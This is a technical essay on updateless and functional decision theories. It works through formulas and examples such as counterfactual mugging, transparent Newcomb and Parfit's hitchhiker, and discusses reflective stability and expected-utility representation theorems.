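Dai's revision, UDT1.1, chooses the answers together. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions formally and calls the original UDT1. In UDT1.1, the mathematical intuition M takes a whole function f from inputs to outputs. M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would have the histories E if the algorithm implemented f. The agent calculates

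EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for every f, and finds the function f* with the highest value. When it receives X, it returns f*(X). The calculation doesn't depend on the input, so the agent can do it once and then look up its answers. In the coin game it compares all four rows of the table and asks for $20 either way.

UDT1.1 chooses a policy, which is a function from inputs to outputs, by its expected utility. This would be extremely hard to do in practice, as *UDT1.01* points out. For example, an agent might have two possible actions and see one of two things at each of ten steps. It needs an action for each of the 1,023 possible sequences of fewer than ten observations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. UDT1.1 is better understood as a definition of the best choice than as a program anybody could run.

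For small problems there is a simpler way to write it. Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* describes a toy version of UDT, in which a possible world and a policy together determine an outcome. The expected utility of a policy π is then

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × u(w, π)

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and u(w, π) is the utility that results in w if the agent follows π. The policy appears in full on the right-hand side because what happens in a world could depend on any part of it, including what the agent would do after observations it never makes there.

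### How conditioning follows from choosing a policy

Usually, what happens in a world depends only on what the agent does in it. Suppose that the agent makes one observation in each world and makes the same one whatever its policy. Suppose too that the utility in that world depends only on the action it takes after that observation. If π(x) is the action that policy π assigns to observation x, the sum can be grouped by observation:

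EU(π) = Σ over x of [ Σ over worlds with x of P(w) × u(w, π(x)) ]

The only part of the policy that appears in the bracket for x is π(x). The agent can therefore find the best policy by choosing, for each observation separately, the action that maximizes that observation's bracket.

Now divide the bracket for x by P(x), the total prior probability of the worlds in which the agent observes x. Since P(w) / P(x) is the conditional probability P(w | x), the result is

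Σ over worlds with x of P(w | x) × u(w, a)

for each action a. This is EU(a | x), the quantity that a Bayesian maximizes after conditioning on x. P(x) is the same positive number for every action, so dividing by it can't change which one comes first. The best policy tells the agent to do exactly what conditioning would.

Say there is a 0.3 chance of rain, and the forecast is right 80% of the time whether or not it rains. Being caught in the rain without an umbrella has a utility of −10, carrying one on a dry day has a utility of −2, and everything else is 0. The prior probabilities are:

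| | Wet forecast | Dry forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| No rain | 0.14 | 0.56 |

On a wet forecast, taking the umbrella scores 0.14 × (−2) = −0.28, and leaving it at home scores 0.24 × (−10) = −2.4. A Bayesian would first divide the probabilities by 0.38, the chance of a wet forecast, and get −0.74 and −6.32. The umbrella scores higher either way, and the ratio between the two scores is the same. On a dry forecast, the undivided scores are −1.12 with the umbrella and −0.6 without it, so the agent leaves it at home.

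The winning scores add up to −0.88, the value of following the forecast. Always carrying an umbrella is worth −1.4, never carrying one is worth −3, and acting against the forecast is worth −3.52.

*What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, a 2010 explainer on LessWrong, considers agents who act more than once. It calls the usual method of conditioning on the data and then maximizing expected utility "naive decision theory". This method still works if the agent never forgets what it knew and everything in the problem is either its own choice or a chance event with fixed probabilities. The agent can then start from the last choice and work backwards. If its total utility is the sum of the utilities from each move, it can even solve each choice separately.

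The online encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories*, on Arbital, likewise notes that updateful and updateless choice lead to the same policies in normal problems. It describes the other problems as cases where an agent's payoff depends on how it would behave given any input, including inputs it doesn't receive.

### The step that fails

Counterfactual mugging is one of these cases. The derivation assumed that the utility in each world depends only on what the agent does in that world, but in Nesov's version the prize on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

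The worlds can still be sorted by what the agent observes, but the brackets are no longer independent. The tails bracket is worth 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50 if the agent pays and $0 if it refuses, so an agent that looked only at this bracket would refuse. But paying also adds 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 to the heads bracket. The total is $4,950, so the updateless agent pays.

Even here, the rescaling step of conditioning doesn't change which choice is better. Dividing $4,950 by the 0.5 probability of tails gives $9,900, and paying still beats refusing. Conditioning changes the decision because it also drops the heads world, whose outcome depends on the agent's choice. For the same reason, Dai allowed his algorithm to ignore a program only if nothing in it depends on the algorithm's output.

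The derivation also fails if the agent's policy affects what it observes. In Parfit's hitchhiker, you are stranded in a desert, and a driver who can read your intentions will take you to town only if you would pay him when you get there. Being left in the desert is worth 0, and being rescued is worth 10, or 9 if you pay. Once you are in town, you know you have been rescued, so keeping the money is worth 10 and paying is worth 9. But a policy of paying is worth 9 and a policy of refusing is worth 0, because the driver leaves behind anyone who would refuse.

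*UDT1.01* also describes a case in which conditioning makes people pay too readily. Your house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. A reliable predictor sends you a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or you will respond to the letter by sending her $100. An evidential decision theorist who has conditioned on the letter pays, because paying is then strong evidence that the house has no termites. But if your policy is to pay, you get the letter whenever there are no termites, and you lose 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199 on average. If your policy is to refuse, you get the letter only when there are termites, and you lose just the $100 average cost of termites, which is the same under either policy.

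The same problem can arise without a predictor if the agent is forgetful enough. An absent-minded driver comes to two exits that look the same, and at the second he can't remember whether he has already passed the first. Suppose that taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability p whenever he sees an exit, his expected utility is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3. He can't work out how likely he is to be at the first exit before choosing p, because how often he reaches the second exit depends on p. The explainer recommends using the same method UDT uses everywhere, which is to choose the probability of each action that maximizes expected utility under the prior, without conditioning on the situation.

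### What giving up conditioning means

The claim that an updateless agent gives up conditioning could mean that it stops learning from what it observes, that it stops using conditional probabilities to value its actions, or that it still cares about worlds it has ruled out. UDT doesn't commit an agent to all three.

An updateless agent does learn. It carries an umbrella after a wet forecast and leaves it at home after a dry one, and in the urn example its predictions change with every ball. *UDT1.01* says that "observations are for locating yourself", meaning that the agent uses them to determine which part of its policy to carry out. It can also calculate conditional probabilities when asked. The explainer argues that once an agent's policy is fixed, these probabilities don't depend on its utility function, though commenters disagreed about cases in which an agent has copies or can't tell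 where it is.

UDT gives up valuing actions by conditional probabilities, but this makes no practical difference by itself. An agent that drops every ruled-out world but never rescales the probabilities of the others would still choose as a Bayesian does. On a wet forecast it would compare −0.28 with −2.4. In counterfactual mugging it would compare −$50 for paying with $0 for refusing, so it would refuse to pay Omega.

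An updateless agent pays because it still cares about the heads world. A commenter on *How Not to be Stupid*, a LessWrong post introducing a series on Bayesian decision theory, wrote that updating your beliefs isn't quite "reflectively consistent" because you have to keep caring about counterfactuals. But that reason concerns what an agent cares about, and an agent can be certain that the coin landed tails while still caring about the heads world.

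Fallenstein separates belief from choice with a problem credited to the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh. A million people, including you, sit in separate rooms. Omega tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It asks everybody to say H or T if the coin lands heads, but only one person, chosen at random, if it lands tails. Humanity does very well if all the answers match the coin, and dies out otherwise. Everybody wants humanity to survive and reasons in the same way.

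Suppose Omega asks you. Omega was certain to ask you if the coin landed heads and had a one in a million chance of asking you if it landed tails, so the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favor of heads. If you calculate expected utility with those odds, and assume that everyone else Omega asks will answer as you do, you say H. But humanity survives only 0.1% of the time if everybody has a policy of saying H, compared with 99.9% if everybody has a policy of saying T. Fallenstein thinks you are right to believe the coin probably landed heads, but that you should still say T.

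One commenter replied that an agent who conditions needn't say H, because she would be wrong to take credit for a decision that she shares with others. If she counts herself as responsible for a millionth of the result on heads and all of it on tails, the factors of a million cancel, and the odds return to 999 to 1 in favor of T. She then avoids the bad policy, but only because this adjustment exactly cancels the effect that conditioning had on her choice. The same adjustment doesn't help in the original counterfactual mugging, where the agent already assigns tails a probability of one.

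### Updating as indifference

In the comments on *SUDT*, Fallenstein describes updating as a change in what the agent wants. The agent keeps its prior but assigns a constant utility, say zero, to every world in which it doesn't make its present observation, so those worlds add nothing to its expected utility. If its policy doesn't affect what it observes, it ranks its actions just as it would after conditioning. In counterfactual mugging, the agent gives the $10,000 prize no weight and refuses to pay.

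So someone who refuses to pay might already be following UDT. A commenter suggested that most people care more about what happens in worlds they inhabit, and that a person who cared only about those worlds would reject Omega's offer by Fallenstein's own rule. Fallenstein agreed, but replied that an agent's values are part of the decision problem, and a decision theory shouldn't dictate them. Conditioning and UDT still differ for an agent who wants good things to happen in every possible world, because only conditioning would have her ignore the ruled-out worlds when she chooses.

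Fallenstein doubted, for two reasons, that everyone who conditions could be described as indifferent in this way. One was a thought experiment in which Fallenstein imagined being a merely possible person whose predicted choices affect the real world, and still cared what happened.

The other reason concerns choices that affect whether you exist. Suppose Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press a button. You value the world at 5 if it contains you and at 8 if it doesn't. The rule of indifference replaces the 8 with 0, so you press. If you subtract 10 from both values, they become −5 and −2. Shifting every utility by the same amount shouldn't affect any choice, but indifference replaces the −2 with 0, so you no longer press. Your choice therefore depends on an arbitrary zero point. Ordinary conditioning doesn't use one, so indifference is not just a redescription of it.

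People can also care about ruled-out worlds to different degrees. Suppose Omega still asks for $100 on tails but offers only $101 on heads. Someone who gives the ruled-out world full weight would pay, for an average gain of 50 cents. Someone who gives it 98% weight would refuse, because she would value the prize at 0.5 × 0.98 × $101 = $49.49, less than the $50 that paying costs her on average. Selfishness, which troubled Dai in Bomb, also made him less than totally sure of UDT's answer to counterfactual mugging. He told Fallenstein that the temptation to refuse seemed closely related to selfishness.

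### Reflective stability

One argument for UDT doesn't depend on finding it intuitive to pay Omega. Even defenders of conditioning agree that an agent who expects Omega to toss the coin tomorrow should bind itself tonight to pay. If the agent can rewrite its own code, it can do this by turning itself into an agent that pays. An agent that conditions first would therefore choose to replace its own decision rule. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it has no wish to replace it, so conditioning first isn't reflectively stable in this case.

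An agent that follows UDT1.1 has no such reason to change. A rewritten version would still map inputs to outputs, so it would implement some policy. The agent has already chosen the best policy according to its prior, so rewriting itself can't produce a better one. This assumes that others respond only to what the agent does or would do. For example, if Omega gave a million dollars to anyone whose code didn't contain UDT, a UDT agent would want to rewrite itself.

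Stability matters to people who hope to build AI systems that can modify themselves. *UDT1.01* argues that if a system will predictably replace its decision procedure, the work that went into the original is wasted. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that two standard formulations of decision theory can't describe an idealized procedure for artificial systems to approximate, and present policy selection as one of two promising ways forward. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that they persist over time. Earlier work dealt with agents that had to prove their actions met some criterion, and ran into serious trouble with Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the soundness of its own proofs. *Understanding Trust* instead sketches basic tiling results for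 agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of UDT.

However, the argument from stability supports less than UDT recommends. The agent that expects Omega tomorrow rewrites itself because heads is still possible tonight. If it already knew the coin had landed tails, it would have no reason to change. Suppose Omega reveals that it tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on heads. You have seen a blue sky all your life, so there was never a time when you could have gained by becoming someone who pays. A UDT agent whose prior gives the green sky a probability of one half would pay anyway.

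An AI's programmer might provide the earlier standpoint that the AI itself never had. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed that an AI should do what its programmer would have wanted. It should act as if the programmer, with unlimited time and computing power, had written a table of the best output for every input it could receive, and look up the entry for its actual input. This table is a policy, and by the programmer's probabilities when writing it, the best entry for counterfactual mugging is to pay. But a programmer who has also seen only blue skies would have no reason to write "pay" beside Omega's story about a green sky. To get that answer, the agent must evaluate its policy with a prior from before anyone had looked at the sky.

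## Functional decision theory: the observation as an input

In Dai's algorithm, the agent uses an observation to identify which of its possible outputs it is choosing, and does not update its prior. FDT handles observations in much the same way, but Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a relative of causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist asks what would happen if she performed a certain act, whereas a functional decision theorist asks what would happen if her way of deciding led to that act, both in her own case and wherever somebody else copies or predicts it.

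### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. More than one physical system can compute the same function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if a predictor has an accurate model of you, her prediction and your choice will match unless one of you makes a mistake.

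Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, the behavior of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down whatever a calculator in Paris shows, then she would have written a different number if the calculator had shown one. Correlation alone isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris instead.

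Suppose twins who reason identically play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because she can't affect her twin's choice and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 either way. Her twin does the same, so they get $1,000 each. An FDT agent asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. She cooperates, because they each get $1,000,000 if that reasoning leads to cooperation and only $1,000 if it leads to defection.

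Evidential decision theorists also cooperate, since cooperating is good evidence that the twin will too. They disagree with FDT when no shared computation explains a correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer. On the standard account, an evidential decision theorist doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion neither copies nor predicts her reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is badly confused, since the agent has to be unsure of her own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares says that causal decision theory and FDT both respect the world's causal structure, which evidential decision theory neglects, and that only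 FDT also respects the world's logical structure.

### Where the observation goes

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a formula that all three theories share:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

The sum runs over possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of o. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would occur if the agent did a after observing x. The theories differ in how they calculate that probability.

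Let V be the utility of whatever outcome occurs, OBS what the agent observes and ACT what it does. Each theory selects the action a with the highest value of one of these:

evidential: E[V | OBS = x, ACT = a]

causal: E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]

functional: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

E[V | …] is the expected value of V given the terms after the bar. The do operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream and leaves the rest unchanged. To use the operator, an agent needs a probability distribution P and a graph G of which variables depend on which. An FDT agent's graph includes logical dependence as well as the causal dependence that a causal decision theorist's graph is limited to. A prediction can therefore be downstream of her decision function even though the predictor made it yesterday.

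An agent using the evidential or causal formula conditions on the fact that she observed x. The functional formula omits "OBS = x" and includes x only as an input to the function whose output she is choosing, just as 6,288 was an input to the calculators. If she observed y instead, she would keep the same P and set a different variable, FDT(P, G, y), so she can respond to anything she observes without conditioning on it.

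### Transparent Newcomb

The difference matters in the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. You can now see into both boxes. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that you would take only that box on seeing it full. You see the $1,000,000 and must decide whether to also take the $1,000 in the first box.

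Causal and evidential decision theorists condition on seeing that the box is full. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so they take both.

An FDT agent compares what would happen if her decision function returned "one box" on the input "full" with what would happen if it returned "both". Assume that she takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty:

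| Response to a full box | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Box full, gets $1,000,000 | Box empty, gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Box empty, gets $1,000 | Box full, gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

She leaves the $1,000 behind. Although she sees a full box, the second row gives most of the weight to a world where it is empty, because she supposes that if she took both boxes, she would probably have seen it empty. Schwarz remarks in *On Functional Decision Theory* that under FDT it is irrelevant that you can see the million.

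Yudkowsky and Soares's expression for this case includes "OBS = full", but they don't use it in their arithmetic. If they did, the agent would again compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and would take both boxes.

They also argue that an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold here, because seeing the full box leads her to make a choice she would rather be predicted not to make. An FDT agent doesn't need a blindfold, because she acts as she would have committed to act.

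An agent who doesn't condition on what she observes may still give in to blackmail, however. In another of their cases, a blackmailer can run a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the demand. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay. Her response depends on how likely she was to receive the demand, which someone who conditions on having received it would ignore.

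### Conditioning and dependence are separate questions

FDT differs from causal decision theory in how the agent uses an observation and in what kind of dependence the agent counts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that a theory can adopt either change without the other.

An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the decision, the prediction and the utility. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism variable for each of these, which determines how that variable responds to its causes. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as its policy if the agent makes only one decision. An arrow from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism means that the predictor bases her prediction on how the agent decides.

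If D is the decision, d a particular choice and obs what the agent has observed, the three theories maximize:

evidential: E[U | D = d, obs]

causal: E[U | do(D = d), obs]

functional: E[U | do(decision rule)]

The formula in functional decision theory contains no observation. The agent finds the best rule and then uses its observation to look up what the rule prescribes.

In this formula, do covers logical effects as well as physical ones. MacDermott and colleagues also consider agents that choose a rule without conditioning but count only physical effects, and agents that count logical effects but still condition. Together with the evidential versions, that makes six theories:

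| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

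In transparent Newcomb, every agent that conditions takes both boxes, while every updateless agent takes only one. This holds even for an updateless causal theorist, who doesn't need to appeal to logical dependence because the predictor responds to her decision rule, and a different rule would have physically caused a different prediction. FDT's unusual idea of dependence therefore doesn't explain why its agents leave the $1,000 behind.

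Only the other change matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the players observe nothing that could rule out a world. Suppose the twins are programs with the same source code. An updateless causal theorist defects because she imagines her own copy of the code compiling differently while her twin's stays the same. An FDT agent imagines every copy compiling differently, so it cooperates.

If an agent chooses a rule instead of an action but still conditions on seeing the full box, her best rule is to take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that acting as she would have committed herself to act requires both choosing a rule and not conditioning on what she sees.

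The timing of a commitment matters to an agent who counts only physical effects. According to LessWrong's article on UDT, a causal decision theorist in counterfactual mugging refuses to commit herself if she gets the chance only after Omega has scanned her. She refuses even if she doesn't yet know how the coin landed, because nothing she does now can change the scan. An evidential decision theorist would still commit then, provided she regards her choice as evidence of what Omega's simulation does. The updateless causal theorist in the table avoids the problem only because the graph makes her decision rule a cause of the prediction.

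MacDermott and colleagues also use their graphs to explain why the predictor must predict what you would do if you saw a full box. Some versions of the problem say only that she fills the box if she predicts that you will take one box. In those versions, you could decide to take one box if the second is empty and both if it's full. She would then be wrong whatever she did, so nobody could reliably predict your choice. She can still reliably predict your decision rule, including what it prescribes for a full box.

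### Actions or policies

MacDermott and colleagues' functional formula selects a whole decision rule, while the one in the 2017 paper selects an action for the observation the agent has made. They acknowledge that they are simplifying, and warn against confusing choosing a single action with conditioning. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, but as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

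*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes one of these problems. Somebody clones an agent and randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role, and then they play a version of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

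The two roles are different observations, so the guard sets FDT(P, G, guard) and the inmate sets FDT(P, G, inmate). A function can return different actions for different inputs, so neither variable is downstream of the other. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and average −0.5. A policy of cooperating in both roles would have averaged 3.5, and a policy of cooperating in only one would have averaged 0.5.

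Dai found the same fault in his first version of UDT, and the same fix works here. A commenter pointed to the footnote in the FDT paper and suggested having the function return a policy. The post's author agreed that this seemed to solve the problem, and added a note that the criticism applies to the paper's formula but not necessarily to the version its authors prefer.

### Which observations are inputs

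An FDT agent that chooses policies still needs a starting distribution P. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an agent's model of the world might be "a full Bayesian probability distribution updated on her observations thus far." If so, she may have conditioned on many observations before she applies the formula.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's decision depends on what she treats as the input x. If she treats seeing tails as x, she pays Omega. If she has already updated P on seeing tails and treats only Omega's request as x, she refuses, even though she applies the same formula.

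In their examples, Yudkowsky and Soares put the background facts in P, such as the predictor's 99% accuracy, and treat what the agent sees during the problem as x. This works well in a written example, where the writer has decided where the problem begins. An actual agent would have learned about the predictor from observations too, and the formula doesn't specify which observations belong in P and which in x. If she treats those about the predictor as inputs, she needs a prior from before she knew which predictors exist, and that prior must also cover possibilities like No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. If she instead puts every observation into P, she follows an updateful version of functional decision theory and takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem.

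*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, by Demski, proposes that the agent follow UDT at each step, using a prior that already includes its observations up to some earlier cutoff. The cutoff moves forward without limit as time passes. The agent can then learn what sort of world it lives in and still be updateless about what it has seen since the cutoff.

In Yudkowsky's earlier theory, timeless decision theory, the agent conditions on much more. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) extended causal graphs to include computations whose results the agent doesn't yet know, and described the agent as one of those computations. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, his short summary of the theory, has the agent condition on the known starting conditions of its own computation. His formula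 in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* likewise uses the probability that an outcome would follow from the computation's output, given the "rest of universe".

Despite this conditioning, the agent still pays in Parfit's hitchhiker. After reaching town, it reasons that if its computation had returned "refuse", the driver would have left it in the desert. It can consider that possibility because the rescue depends on the computation's output. In counterfactual mugging, the coin doesn't depend on anything the agent computes. Once the agent has conditioned on tails, its output can't affect whether there is a heads world to collect from. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no general theory under which the agent would pay Omega.

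### Dai's objection to the graph

FDT drops this conditioning on observations but keeps the causal graph, which Dai does not endorse. LessWrong's article quotes Soares as saying that Dai would rather condition on a logical statement of the form "this source code returns this output", using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about logic. The agent would then be conditioning on its own possible output rather than on what it has seen. Dai has said that his approach seems simpler and that he knows of no compelling argument for the causal-graph approach, though he is glad for others to investigate it. Soares recalls this as one of the reasons Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

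Either way, the agent has to reason about something impossible. If its function returns "one box" on a given input, it does so necessarily, and a world where it returns "both" on that input is like a world where 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false. But they say that working out the graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

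MacDermott and colleagues are more pessimistic about what an FDT agent could know, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how she would find out what depends logically on her decision rule. They suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute. An agent following it needs to know only how decision rules correlate with results. The two theories differ only on problems that philosophers already suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. The updateless evidential agent chooses the decision rule that maximizes E[U | decision rule], so she doesn't condition on observations either.

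## The case for expected utility over policies

Each updateless theory described so far gives weight to worlds that the agent knows are not actual and selects whatever has the highest expected utility. An agent could instead combine those worlds in some other way, for example by choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad. Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares say fairly little about why it shouldn't, and the fuller arguments come from other people.

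### A placeholder and a borrowed theorem

Dai wrote in a parenthesis in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that his algorithm assumes expected utility is the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty, and asked readers to "consider it a temporary placeholder until that problem is solved." He quoted this remark in March 2026 in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, replying to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who had found it weird that UDT was written in terms of expected utility. Dai added that the problem was still open as far as he knew.

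The only averaging Dai's algorithm requires is over the agent's mathematical uncertainty, the step he called temporary. His probabilities express doubt about how various programs will run if the agent gives a certain output. In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, the agent has no such doubt. In Dai's version, it knows that giving Omega the money leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, and that refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so it only has to decide which pair of balances it prefers. Dai has the agent average each pair, so it gives. But his utility function can apply to a whole list of histories at once, so an agent could instead value each pair by its smaller balance. It would then refuse, because $100 is more than $0, and it would still be running Dai's algorithm.

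Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT "borrows" the representation theorem that James Joyce published in 1999. Joyce starts with how an agent ranks prospects under different suppositions, such as the supposition that it takes one box, and how likely it considers different results under each one. If the ranking and the likelihood judgments satisfy his axioms, the agent will want to maximize expected utility as defined by the formula that evidential, causal and functional decision theory share.

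The theorem doesn't specify how to calculate the probability that an act would lead to a given outcome. In Joyce's view, causal and evidential theorists agree about how to value prospects and disagree only about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate an act. Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as a third perspective. None of this requires the agent to condition on its observations. The preferences in the theorem are conditional only on a supposition, and an agent can suppose that it takes one box without having observed anything.

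It is less clear that the theorem suits what an FDT agent supposes. Schwarz objected that Joyce has an agent suppose that an act takes place, while FDT can have her suppose something that would probably prevent the act. She can avoid this problem by supposing only that her decision function returns a certain output, such as "both" on the input "full" in the transparent Newcomb problem. That could be true even if she never saw a full box, just as a calculator could be set to show 7,336 for a sum that nobody enters.

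If the function returns "one box", however, she is supposing an impossibility that FDT still can't account for satisfactorily. Joyce's theorem uses her likelihoods under that supposition, so it applies to an FDT agent only if she already has orderly preferences and likelihoods about impossible cases. It doesn't show that a rational agent must have them.

### A policy as a single gamble

A simpler approach is to apply the older theorems to policies instead of actions. An updateless agent chooses a single policy before it observes anything, and every policy gives it a lottery. In the umbrella example, following the forecast is a lottery with a 6% chance of getting soaked, a 14% chance of carrying an umbrella for nothing and an 80% chance of no trouble. Always carrying an umbrella is a lottery with a 70% chance of carrying it for nothing and a 30% chance of no trouble. If the agent's preferences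 among all such lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it has a utility function and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, whereas Leonard Savage derived them from preferences in 1954. According to *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025), axioms like theirs guarantee a utility function on consequences, and Savage's also yield a subjective belief about the state of the world. Savage defined an act as a function from states to consequences. A policy fits this definition because it determines what happens in each possible world, including anything that depends on a prediction of the agent. The policy of paying Omega, for example, is the act that yields $10,000 if the coin lands heads and −$100 if it lands tails.

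A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *On expected utility, part 4*, which is about theorems of this kind, made the same point using the absent-minded driver, who can't tell two exits apart. "Drive on at this exit" has no definite consequence even if he is at the first exit, because the result also depends on what he does at the second. A policy of driving on with a fixed probability gives a definite lottery. If that probability is 2/3, he has a 1/3 chance of getting 0, a 2/9 chance of 4 and a 4/9 chance of 1, for an expected utility of 4/3.

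The states must be defined so that the agent's choice doesn't affect which of them is actual. In the transparent Newcomb problem, "the predictor is right" can be a state if she is equally reliable whatever the policy, but "the second box is full" can't, because that depends on the policy.

The axioms can apply to policies, but that doesn't settle whether an agent has to obey them. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an attractive reason to obey them, which is that people who violate them make patently bad choices in certain multi-stage decision problems. An agent who makes a single choice at the start may not be vulnerable in the same way. In a comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, Garrabrant went further, claiming that every argument for utility he knew of has the agent stop caring about ruled-out worlds. Independence isn't obvious even when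 there is only one choice to make, since some people violate it in Allais's two problems without observing anything in between.

The theorems also require the agent to rank far more lotteries than it will ever face. Without these extra preferences, the axioms don't constrain its choice. Counterfactual mugging, for example, offers two policies, and whichever one the agent picks, some utility function makes it the better one. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) presents the claim in its title as a theorem, which likewise covers how an agent would behave in every possible set-up. This restricts what can count as an outcome. If climbing a mountain is an action, then "I stay off the mountain and the weather is sunny" can't be an outcome, because no set-up could make climbing the mountain lead to it.

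### Fallenstein's lookup table

Fallenstein discussed hypothetical choices in *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012). Researchers can invite you to a lab, offer you ten small gambles and reasonably expect your answers to be consistent, but nobody gets a series of similar choices about how to save the world. A perfect Bayesian would make only one choice ever, because it could work out what to do in every possible situation and write the answers in a lookup table. Why, then, should it matter which table it would have picked from a different set?

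Fallenstein answers that people aren't perfect Bayesians and can't foresee exactly which options they will have. Suppose you own an AI that is a perfect Bayesian, and you must write the formula it will use to choose a table. You don't know which tables it will find available, so your formula has to rank any tables it might come across.

You rank outcomes, and an outcome contains everything about the world that matters to you and nothing else. Fallenstein then requires you to be indifferent between any two tables that give the same probability distribution over outcomes, and concedes that this is "not at all a mild assumption". But if outcomes already include everything you care about, it is hard to see what else could make one table better than another.

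In the argument for independence, Omega sends you a letter saying that it will toss a fair coin next Saturday and that you must choose now whether to bet on heads or tails. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is also a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case it will cancel the game and send you a book. You would bet on heads if you knew Omega was still around, and you wouldn't care how you had bet if you knew it had left. Your bet doesn't affect whether Omega leaves, so you should bet on heads. Fallenstein compares this to a rule that Bayesians already accept for beliefs. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, you should already consider the hypothesis more likely than you do.

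None of this requires an updateless agent to ignore ruled-out worlds. In counterfactual mugging, paying is better if the coin lands heads and refusing is better if it lands tails, so neither policy is at least as good as the other in both cases. Independence alone doesn't determine which to choose. The agent also needs to know how much it wants each result and how probable each side of the coin was.

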